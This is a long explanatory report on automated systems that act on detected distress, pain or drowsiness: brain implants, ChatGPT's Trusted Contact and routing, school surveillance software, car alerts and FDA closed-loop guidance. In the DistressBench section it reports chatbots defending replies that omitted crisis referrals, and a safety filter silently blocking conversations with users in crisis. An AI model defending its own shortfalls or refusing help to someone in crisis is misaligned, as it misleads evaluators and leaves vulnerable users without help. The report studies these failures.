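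The most striking recent result came in November 2026, when a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that all six patients treated with its DeepAxtiv system had improved and five had gone into remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that the study had no control group, and that the team leader founded the company planning registration trials for 2027. Even without any bias, five remissions in six patients is compatible with a true remission rate as low as 36%. The earlier 80% response rate is a better reason for caution than the small sample.

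### When treatment changes its own trigger

A detector is trained on a person's brain activity from before treatment. Stimulation changes that activity, so the earlier relationship between signal and feeling may no longer hold.

Suppose gamma activity is high during 80 of a patient's 100 worst hours. The device stimulates in all 80, and the current lowers gamma activity each time but improves the patient's mood in only 40. The device logs 80 successes, just as the automatic opioid pump logged needless doses as successful treatments. In the 40 hours without relief, the device may stop stimulating because the signal has returned to normal.

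Scangos and colleagues had some evidence against this. In five trials of stimulation in their patient, gamma activity fell in the two where her symptoms improved, but not in the three where they didn't. That is encouraging, but five trials in one person can't show whether the signal would still track her mood after a year of treatment.

The opposite fault is possible if the device picks up its own electrical pulse as gamma activity, because each burst could then trigger another. Engineers can make the device ignore the sensor during and just after a pulse, and a daily cap on stimulation limits the damage if that fails. To account for the brain's own slower response to the current, they need recordings made with stimulation both on and off. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* suggests that recording and stimulating together could separate the brain activity that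 accompanies pain from the activity that accompanies relief. A device should use the pain activity as its trigger and could use the relief activity to check whether treatment has worked.

### Drift, and how to recalibrate

The relationship can also change as tissue heals around an electrode, a doctor changes the patient's medication, or the brain adapts to repeated stimulation. If healing weakened the recorded signal by a fifth, a device with a fixed threshold would make fewer detections and stimulate less often, just as it would if the patient were recovering.

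There is fairly good evidence that the brain signals stay stable over months. Shirvalkar and colleagues trained their models on the first 70% of each patient's recordings and tested them on the rest, and AUC was near 0.9 in three of the four patients. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026) compared signals from temporary and permanent electrodes in five patients from the pain trial. The permanent electrodes were implanted an average of 46 days after the temporary ones were removed, about 2 mm from the old positions. In all 17 brain regions, the main rhythm stayed within 1 Hz of its earlier frequency.

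But Leriche and colleagues compared recordings made at the same pain rating, and at least a minute after any stimulation. They showed that the signal looked the same when the pain was the same. They did not test whether a change in the signal still meant the same change in pain, and a trigger depends on that. Liu, Quigg and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain* that chronic pain can last for years yet vary markedly from day to day. A brain pattern that never changes may therefore identify the patient reliably but be useless for deciding when to stimulate.

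A patient's use of the rating scale can also drift. Someone whose usual pain falls from 9 to 4 may start calling a 5 a bad day. A model trained on the old ratings would then be wrong by the patient's current standard, even though neither the electrode nor the brain signal had changed.

Recalibration means collecting new ratings and recordings and checking the detector against them. The team should collect some ratings at random times, including when the device has detected nothing, and some while stimulation is off or replaced by sham stimulation. Without the off and sham periods, the detector could learn to recognise the after-effects of stimulation. The team should test any updated detector on later recordings before letting it control stimulation, and keep the old settings so they can restore them.

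Patients in the 2023 pain study gave an average of 320 reports each, and few people would keep that up for the life of an implant. A hospital could ask for a few ratings a week and run a fuller check when the number of detections changes sharply, when medication changes, or when the patient says the device has stopped helping. Scangos and colleagues left the question of drift to future work.

Data from one patient cannot show that a detector will work for another. The most useful brain rhythms differed among the four pain patients, and a model trained on chronic pain also recognised pain from a heated probe in only one of them. Scangos's patient had a gamma signal in the amygdala, whereas earlier work described by Krystal and colleagues had linked mood to a slower theta rhythm in the orbitofrontal cortex. *A pilot study of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic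 stress disorder* (Gill, Schneiders and colleagues, 2023) used theta activity in the amygdala. A trial of these devices therefore tests a procedure for building detectors. Each new patient needs a detector that works on their own held-out data, and a hospital needs a rule for what to do when it can't build one.

### Adjusting someone's mood unasked

Scangos's patient could not feel the bursts, which helped with blinding and made the treatment comfortable, but also meant she could not object to any particular burst. She could consent to the treatment in advance, but the device then acted up to 300 times a day without notifying her that it had classified her mood as low.

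In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers who build these systems. More than half raised concerns about how automatic stimulation affects patients' sense of control, and many were also uncertain whether the brain signals were valid.

Patients may want less control over their stimulators than ethicists expect, perhaps because they care more about regaining everyday abilities. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* includes an interview study by Amanda Merner and colleagues with 52 people who had stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Over six months, their wish to control the stimulator declined, while their sense of control over their lives grew.

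That finding may not carry over to depression, because a change in mood can alter the judgement a person uses to assess the change. The same review lists a study of psychiatric symptoms after stimulation for Parkinson's disease, with a title that begins "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". A person made unusually elated by stimulation may be especially reluctant to have it reduced, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the setting is right.

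Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some wondered how much of what they felt was still their own. Severe depression can also make people feel unlike themselves. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness, but they and their families had to adjust to the change.

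Goering and colleagues have argued that people always depend on others to steady their moods, and that a device can support someone's agency as a good friend does. The comparison holds only in part, because a friend who finds someone crying can ask why, and may decide that grief after a funeral needs no correction. An amygdala electrode cannot detect why the person is sad. If a device stimulates the brain whenever it detects sadness, it could relieve a depressed person but also blunt ordinary grief.

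Most of these interviews concern stimulation that clinicians set and adjust, since very few people have lived with a device that responds to their mood. Until more have, a reasonable design would give the patient a visible record of when the device acted, a simple way to pause it, and a daily limit agreed in advance. The clinical team should ask about the goals of treatment before surgery and again during both active and sham periods, because the patient's answer may depend on whether the current is on. With the patient's permission, they should also ask someone who lives with the patient, such as a partner, who can't measure the patient's mood either but whose judgment isn't directly affected by the stimulation.

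## Judge systems that act on distress or drowsiness outside medicine

Chatbots, school laptops and cars also act on signs of distress or drowsiness. Their users often lack the protections of a patient with a brain implant, who has agreed to surgery and has a clinical team that can change the settings. These products reach far more people than any implant does, and their makers publish much less about how often the products are wrong.

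### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, building on the alerts it already sent to parents of teenage users. According to OpenAI, it works like this:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off unless they do.
2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
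3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start that conversation.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but quotes nothing from the chat.

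This is a careful design. The user consents in advance, when they are more likely to be thinking clearly, and gets a warning before any disclosure. OpenAI also promises on its help page that a conversation goes to the reviewers only after the user has received that warning. If the user responds by phoning the friend, the feature has achieved its purpose without OpenAI disclosing anything.

Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether removal during the review stops a pending message. The one-hour figure is a target, and the Pulitzer Center's account of a tiny team that could not keep up is a reason to ask for measured times. The contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

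### Who has switched it on

In September 2026 NPR looked at how users learn about Trusted Contact. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. ChatGPT's first reply to a direct question about the feature suggested that the user might be thinking of another app. It confirmed that the feature existed only after a second prompt. Trusted Contact did not work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that.

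OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Adoption limits the benefit more than accuracy does. If one in 50 of the million or more users who discuss suicide and self-harm each week had named a contact, even a perfect detector could bring in a friend for only about 20,000 of them.

The experts NPR interviewed disagreed about who would sign up. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt, and they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to enrol. If both are right, as seems likely, the feature will mostly reach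 people who already have someone to turn to.

OpenAI's launch post and help page do not report how many flags the reviewers dismiss, how many messages concern someone who was not in danger, or how many users in danger the monitoring misses. OpenAI could count the dismissals from its own records, and could ask users and contacts a few weeks later whether a message had been justified. Missed cases are harder to count, because someone would have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, which would clearly intrude on users' privacy.

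### Two alerts in 450 prompts

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's alerts comes from the version for parents. In the summer of 2026, testers from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates products for children, posed as teenagers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that they sent 450 messages covering suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, and parents received two alerts.

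The figure of two in 251 does not measure the detector's sensitivity. A message can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert to a parent, and one alert can cover a whole conversation. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also shows that some of the accounts tested before the product's launch had no linked parent.

In a separate test by Common Sense Media, testers talked about these subjects for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking an account can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that much of the testing came before the full launch. It has committed to alerting parents within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. It also suspected that alerts depended partly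 on an account's history. If so, a teenager who opens a new account in a crisis would have less protection than one who has used ChatGPT for months, and parents would have no way of knowing.

### What ChatGPT does without a reviewer

In ChatGPT, software alone decides when to move a user in acute distress to a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the switch applies whichever model the user had chosen, because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

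Many paying users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides", and reports that users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. A wrong switch does little harm to one person, but a user who is grieving rather than in danger may notice that the replies have changed in tone and not know why. An on-screen notice of the switch would take little effort to add and would let the user correct the software.

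Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also carried short notes about some warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these notes, which a model writes, "safety summaries". OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They help ChatGPT detect warning signs that no single conversation reveals.

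In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note can affect conversations on other days, whereas a mistaken switch to another model ends with the reply. OpenAI does not describe any way for users to read or correct the notes. The company also reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" with its latest changes. It gives no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

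### Recognising a crisis, then helping

The mildest response a chatbot can make to a suicidal user is to suggest a person or service that could help. A needless suggestion does so little harm that even a weak suspicion justifies it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

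The research behind such reports is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, and the clinicians heavily revised it. Twenty-five AI models replied, and a panel of three AI judges marked each item as met or not. At least one of the judges was also among the models tested, but a panel with no judge in common produced nearly the same ranking. The table shows the share of checklist items met, weighted by importance.

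| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one item about getting help. This is the figure most likely to mislead, because a model could fail by naming a general helpline when the clinician had asked for a specific service. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these failures and found that the model still offered some route to a human in 94.5% of them. If that sample is typical, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis, and offered none in their final reply in about 6%.

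The news reports also overstated how well the models recognized distress. The models met every recognition item in only about two-thirds of the conversations, according to a calculation from the study's totals. Some of the failures are debatable, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the distress or can show recognition through its content.

Two other results matter more for a system that acts. The models' average score barely changed as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan. And one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations because of a safety filter, which blocked 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that checked only for harmful output would have counted every empty response as a success.

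Rein and colleagues also asked models to compare their own reply, which had missed an item, with one that met it. The models usually chose their own. When the missed item was about getting help, 39.4% of their explanations defended leaving it out as the right choice. That may sometimes be correct, since a user who gets a helpline number after every sad remark may stop reading them. The study does not settle whether a given message needs one, which is a clinical question.

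Length also contributed to the top score. The leading model's replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 for the field, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not read a reply that long. The conversations were simulated, and most had no more than three user messages, so they can't show whether better replies keep people safer.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. An alert system also has the most trouble with this material, because a user's story can be either a disguised confession or only fiction.

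### Software that scans pupils' writing

Many American schools pay companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what pupils write in documents, emails and chats on school accounts or devices. The software looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence. Gaggle's employees check the flagged material and pass serious cases to school staff, by telephone when the danger seems immediate. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to visit the pupil's home.

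Not all of these companies have people check alerts. Researchers at the University of California San Diego reviewed the websites of 14 such companies in 2025 and found that 12 monitored pupils around the clock, but only six mentioned a human review team. Mishandling an alert is most dangerous at night, because the counsellor who knows the pupil has gone home. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, 44% of teachers said that police had contacted pupils at their school because of the monitoring.

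Some alerts have probably saved lives. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who had written to a friend that she planned to take an overdose. The software alerted a school counsellor, who called the police. By the time an officer and the girl's mother reached her, she had already taken pills. They got her to hospital, which would have been too late if the alert had waited until morning.

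The same newspaper described police waking a family at night over a poem their 17-year-old daughter had written years earlier. The best public figures on false alarms come from a 2025 Associated Press investigation. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. These alerts covered every kind of concern, so the share of false alarms among suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower.

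A false alarm can harm the student as well as waste a counsellor's time. The Associated Press also reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing people that she made in a chat on her school account. They strip-searched her and held her overnight. Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence, so staff had little freedom to treat the message as a joke once the software had flagged it. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, but no one has published how many of those children needed one.

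Monitoring can also do harm even when every alert is correct. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring and received access to almost 3,500 unredacted pieces of pupils' writing, some about depression and heartbreak. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had revealed their sexuality or gender identity, or that of someone they knew.

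There is very little evidence on whether the software reduces suicide. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report. Staff described at-risk pupils whom they would not have found without the software, but the researchers found hardly any independent evidence on its accuracy, benefits or harms. Companies that publicise counts of lives saved are assuming that the flagged pupils would have died without the alerts.

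A single district can't settle the question from its own records. About one in 10,000 older American teenagers dies by suicide each year, so a district with 10,000 of them would expect roughly one death a year and might see none or three by chance. A convincing study would introduce the software at different times in many randomly chosen districts and compare hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide. It would also count police visits, involuntary examinations and pupils who stopped writing honestly. Until someone does this, the rescues are good reason to send alerts to a trained counsellor who can telephone the family, but not to send police by default.

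### From a warning to stopping the car

Drowsiness is easier to act on than distress because a car can test its estimate by alerting the driver. A camera tracks the driver's eyelids and head, or software detects drifting and sudden steering corrections. If these signs suggest sleepiness, the car makes a sound. A driver who was only squinting at the sun responds and drives on. The car's next action depends increasingly on whether the driver responds, and less on the original estimate.

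| Step | What triggers it | What a mistake costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light or chime | Signs of drowsiness | Annoyance, and a driver who may switch the warning off |
| Louder alarm, vibrating seat or jolt of the brakes | No response to the chime | A startled driver |
| Slowing in lane with hazard lights on | Still no response | Drivers behind have to brake |
| Stopping, and in some cars calling for help | Still no response | A stationary car on a fast road |

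Volkswagen's Emergency Assist begins when the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating. It sounds a warning, jolts the brakes and, if the driver still doesn't respond, stops the car while keeping it in its lane. Suppose that only one in 1,000 drivers whom the car suspects of being unconscious really is, and that a conscious driver ignores both the warning and the jolt once in 10,000 times. Among drivers who respond to neither, 91% would be unconscious. The two checks would therefore make the estimate good enough to justify stopping the car, without any improvement to its sensors.

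Estimates of drowsiness are not reliable enough to use alone. In 2019 researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington published 30 hours of video of 60 people who had recorded themselves when, by their own account, they were alert, slightly tired and drowsy. The team's software identified the right state about 65% of the time, compared with about 58% for people who judged the same kind of video.

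The European Union does not demand much more. Every new car sold there since July 2024 must have a drowsiness warning that works at motorway speeds. Manufacturers test it against drivers' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8. But a system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, so it could miss more than half of the sleepy drivers in its test. Since July 2026, new cars must also warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, which at higher speeds means about three and a half seconds. That rule concerns where the eyes point, which a camera can measure directly.

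These rules require a warning and let the manufacturer decide whether the car should also stop itself. A 40% standard is defensible for a chime that drivers can ignore, since catching four sleepy drivers in ten is better than catching none, but it would be a poor basis for braking. A driver who keeps going because the chime hasn't sounded could also be worse off than with no chime.

### The American plan to stop impaired drivers

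Under a 2021 US law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, must require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers. The technology must work passively, without asking the driver to do anything, and must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. NHTSA published an early request for information in January 2024 that focused mostly on alcohol, and it missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

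The step-by-step approach that works for an unconscious driver fails for a drunk one, who can respond to a chime. The car can't use that response to check for drunkenness, so it has to rely on its first estimate. It also acts before the journey or early in it, when a mistake leaves a sober person stranded.

NHTSA has warned that even a very accurate system for blocking drunk drivers would make many mistakes nationwide. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that Americans made 227 billion trips as drivers in 2022. If the system wrongly blocked one sober trip in 1,000, it would make about 227 million such errors a year, or some 620,000 a day. Americans report roughly 127 million episodes of drunk driving a year, so even if the system caught every one, only about a third of the blocked trips would involve a drunk driver. Some of the blocked sober drivers would be going to a hospital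 or escaping a violent partner.

Supporters of the law can fairly point out that drunk drivers kill more than 10,000 Americans a year and that their victims did not consent to the risk. That is a strong reason to accept some false alarms, but how many are acceptable depends on what the car does. Limiting a suspected driver's speed would do less harm than refusing to start. A car could also offer a breath test to anyone it was about to block, so that sober drivers could prove the estimate wrong within a minute.

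### Who can refuse, and who pays for a mistake

The three systems differ most in whether the person chose them.

| | Trusted Contact | School monitoring | Emergency stop in a car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The user opts in and can leave | The school decides; pupils rarely can refuse | Comes with the car; passengers and other drivers have no say |
| Can the action be undone? | No, once the contact has read the message | A talk with a counsellor mostly can; a police visit or an arrest can't | Yes, if nobody hits the car |
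| Time available | Often hours, sometimes minutes | Often hours, sometimes minutes | Seconds |
| Who bears a false alarm | The user and a worried friend | The pupil and family | The driver and the traffic behind |
| Who checks first | OpenAI's reviewers | Company or school staff, in some systems nobody | The driver, by responding |

Acting alone is easiest to justify for the car, because there is no time to consult anyone else and it has already prompted the driver, the one person who could correct it. Trusted Contact can usually wait for a reviewer, and its worst mistakes affect someone who accepted that risk. Schools have the weakest case because their action is the most drastic and their pupils have agreed to the least. Pupils often need the school account to do homework, so a consent form that a parent signed in September means little.

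In two of the three systems, the harm from a false alarm also falls on people other than the company responsible for it. A company that sends a needless alert to a school loses almost nothing, while one that misses a suicide may face a lawsuit and terrible publicity, so it has good reason to send too many alerts. A carmaker has more reason for restraint, because drivers who hear needless chimes complain or buy another brand.

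### If the machine were always right

Better detectors would answer most of these objections, but not the one raised by Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), she imagines systems that reliably read people's feelings in real time and argues that they would do harm because they worked.

The argument starts from what people use expressions for. Someone who apologises while still irritated softens their voice and lowers their eyes to show that they accept blame and mean to do better. If a device reports the irritation to the other person, the apology may fail although it was sincere. A nurse who hides her worry to reassure a patient, or a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling pupil, also depends on being able to keep a feeling private. Prégent calls this useful uncertainty between people "epistemic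 friction", which leaves them room to ask, reconsider and forgive.

Defenders of privacy already argue that people need time away from scrutiny to develop as individuals. Prégent adds that everyone would lose if employers, schools and friends treated a readout as the truth about a person, because society would have less room for tact and reconciliation. More accurate devices would make this worse, since people can dismiss a device that is often wrong. Prégent argues that even if manners adapted, the new customs would not serve the same purpose, because nobody could commit to forgiving someone before they fully felt forgiveness.

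That last step is the least convincing. Long-married couples often see the irritation behind an apology and accept the apology anyway. Knowing each other's feelings does not destroy the practice, so the damage must come mainly from treating the reading as a verdict. This leaves Prégent with a narrower but stronger case against giving readings to people with power over the person read. A drowsiness camera that only sounds a chime reveals nothing to anyone else, and European law bars its maker from sharing the data and requires that the data be deleted immediately. Prégent's case would apply to a camera that sent the same reading to a lorry driver's employer.

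The objection applies most directly to school monitoring. A pupil who writes a bleak poem has chosen a way to say something without quite confessing it, and may be deciding whether to tell a teacher. If software forwards the poem, the pupil loses the chance to make that decision.

### The duty to rescue

The strongest reply comes from cases in which someone died because they kept a feeling private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had hidden how bad things were from her parents, her closest friend and her therapist. Months later they found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which she had used as a therapist named Harry. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called.

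Most moral traditions hold that people ought to save a life when they can do so with little sacrifice. A passer-by who sees a child drowning must help even if the child never asked. On this view, a company whose software has correctly recognised a suicidal user is in the same position, and the user's survival matters more than their control over their feelings. Prégent accepts part of this argument, allowing closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings that have their own rules and accountability.

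The comparison with a drowning child is incomplete because a person whose distress is reported may hide it next time. Rottenberg may have confided in a chatbot because it would tell no one. Suppose that supportive replies save three in every 100 suicidal users, and that alerting a relative would save another two. If users who stopped confiding got no help, compulsory alerts would save more people than supportive replies alone only if fewer than 40% of users stopped. No one has measured that share, and a perfect detector would not change it, because it can only detect distress in what people are willing to type.

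Services staffed by humans have faced this choice for decades and still disagree. The American 988 crisis line will send emergency services without a caller's consent when it believes a life is in immediate danger, which it says happens in fewer than 2% of contacts. Trans Lifeline, a helpline for transgender people, refuses to, partly because many of its callers fear the police.

An opt-in feature avoids much of the conflict. People who want a friend alerted can arrange it, and those who would stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert someone can leave the feature off. It would probably not have helped Rottenberg, who might well have declined to name a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. A chatbot could offer users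 like Rottenberg an immediate call or chat with such a person and let them press the button to start it. It could make that offer even when the signs of risk were weak, several times if necessary, without telling anyone what the user had written.

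## Meet the rules for medical devices and emotion recognition

Different laws apply to a pump that doses opioids based on a patient's heartbeat, a chatbot that detects distress in text and a camera that checks faces for stress. The law that applies depends mainly on the maker's stated purpose for the product, the signal it uses and where it operates. Accuracy matters legally only if a law covers the product, and some products are subject to almost no rules.

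### What the FDA means by a closed loop

The FDA's 2023 guidance is the most detailed official advice on machines that measure a patient and then act. It covers devices that use sensor feedback to automatically adjust or maintain a "physiologic variable" by delivering or removing energy, a drug or another regulated substance. Its examples include automatic insulin delivery and machines that adjust an anaesthetic based on EEG signals. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA asks manufacturers to justify which parts they consider relevant to their device.

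An opioid pump controlled by a nociception index fits the definition, but a chatbot that messages a relative does not, because it delivers no energy or drug to the user.

The FDA distinguishes the variable that a device is meant to control from the feedback variable that its sensor measures. In the newborn oxygen example, these are arterial oxygen saturation and the pulse oximeter's reading. The difference matters because a closed-loop device acts on the reading, so a sensor error can change the patient's condition. Suppose the oximeter reads three percentage points too high and the target is 93%. The machine will adjust the oxygen to keep the reading at 93%, which will hold the baby's true saturation at 90%.

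The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may be inadequate in a control loop. Part of the reason is that a nurse using the same oximeter might notice the baby's colour and order a blood test. Delay can also make a sensor inadequate. A four-minute average is tolerable on a screen, but a controller that acts every ten seconds could make 24 adjustments before the average fully reflected the first one.

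Manufacturers often build a closed-loop system using a monitor that is already on sale. The FDA advises them to look up that monitor's recalls and reported problems, and to consider how its new role changes what it must be able to do.

### Is pain a physiologic variable?

The FDA defines a physiologic variable as a quantity or condition "whose value is subject to change and can usually be measured". Pain is a condition that changes, so the question is whether it can be measured. A patient's score from 0 to 10 is a kind of measurement. But a nurse's question doesn't fit the FDA's definition of a sensor, which refers to things like transducers and signal processing.

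One of the FDA's examples suggests that it would not insist on direct measurement. In that example, an anaesthesia system uses EEG sensors to estimate the depth of hypnosis, which nobody can measure directly. The FDA asks makers of such systems to consider how other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools affect the estimate. Nociception under anaesthesia could probably qualify on the same terms. Felt pain in an awake patient is harder to fit, and none of the examples the FDA lists resembles distress.

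A manufacturer could avoid the question by naming the index itself as the variable the pump controls. Engineers can easily verify that a pump keeps an index between 50 and 75. But the manufacturer could then claim only that the pump controls the index, and would still need a clinical trial to show that this helps patients.

### Hazards from the patient, the device and the user

Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change during treatment. The FDA asks device makers to plan for this and for side effects, such as slowed breathing from opioids. A company adapting the Lille controller for a ward would have to address slowed breathing first.

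The FDA also asks makers to identify where the device departs from normal care, such as when a clinician would assess the whole patient but the device uses one measurement. A pump that doses from a pain index alone clearly departs from normal care in this way.

A loop that works as intended can also cause harm, because if it keeps a variable steady while the patient gets worse, the alarm that would have alerted staff may never sound. After a broken leg, for instance, growing pain can be an early sign of dangerous pressure in the muscles. A pump that gave more and more opioid to keep a pain index in range would hide that sign, leaving the rising dose as the only clue. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses and warning users when a device has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

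Device hazards include electrical noise, lost connections, cyberattacks and changes to parts that another company makes. If a monitor company's software update lowered the monitor's index by five points, a pump that relied on the index could give more opioid even though the pump's maker had changed nothing. The FDA wants manufacturers to have a process for detecting such changes.

The FDA suggests limiting the delivery rate, how fast that rate changes and the total amount delivered, to reduce the damage from all these faults. The total should include any drug that the body has received but not yet responded to. The Lille controller's published rules do not limit the total.

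The FDA also cautions about controllers that follow rules taken from clinical practice. If a study tested a dosing table with one adjustment an hour, software that adjusts more often is giving a different treatment. The trial of ANI-guided dosing in gynaecological surgery changed the dose every five minutes, but the Lille computer can change it every ten seconds. Even a clear benefit in that trial would not have shown that the Lille computer was safe.

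Use hazards arise when a person's role changes from giving treatment to watching a machine give it. Besides automation bias, the FDA lists complacency (checking less often because the machine seems reliable), reduced awareness of the patient's condition and loss of skill.

### Starting, stopping and failing safely

Entrance criteria cover the information a device must have about the patient, itself and its surroundings before its automatic mode starts. Hureau's proposed on-screen patient check would serve this purpose. Exit criteria cover the information the device gives the user when the automatic mode ends. An anaesthetist who takes over during an operation needs to know the current rate, how much drug the patient has received and why the device stopped.

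In the FDA's example of a fallback mode, a pump whose sensor is disconnected alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. That could suit remifentanil during surgery, because a ventilator is breathing for the patient and stopping the drug would end pain relief within minutes. On a ward, continuing the opioid could kill a patient whose breathing had already slowed, so the pump should stop and call a nurse.

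The FDA also asks designers to consider how quickly the user can respond. A fallback that is safe for only two minutes is inadequate if the nurse takes ten minutes to respond.

Fallback modes have a more basic limit when a device estimates an internal state, because the estimate may be badly wrong even when every component is working. Software can detect a loose electrode, but a beta-blocker that alters a patient's heartbeat doesn't degrade the signal, so the device will keep operating.

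### Testing the people who supervise

Manufacturers often deal with a remaining risk by telling the user to watch for it. If the instructions rely on someone noticing an unsafe condition and intervening, the FDA wants test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. For a pain pump, a manufacturer might simulate a shift in which each nurse looks after four patients and one patient's pump begins to give an overdose. If only 12 of 20 nurses stopped the pump in time, the instruction to "monitor the patient closely" would not be an adequate safeguard.

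Simulations can miss problems because people behave differently when they know something is about to go wrong. The FDA acknowledges that some automation-related errors appear only in real use and recommends that clinical studies record how staff respond to faults. It also suggests letting trainees experience failures, including missed alerts, during practice.

### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, which many newer systems use. Under the guidance, manufacturers should discuss their plans with the FDA and describe how they trained the model, including how people labelled the data. A good description would show whether they trained a pain detector on patients' own reports or on the strength of an electric shock.

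The FDA's guidance does not cover further issues that implanted stimulators may raise, such as long-term use. A company whose mood detector may drift over five years therefore gets little advice on when to recalibrate it. The guidance also makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies and does not assign devices to risk classes.

### The engineering standard behind it

For technical detail, the FDA repeatedly refers manufacturers to the 2020 edition of IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. The standard treats the patient as the part of the system that turns a dose into a bodily response, which the sensor then measures.

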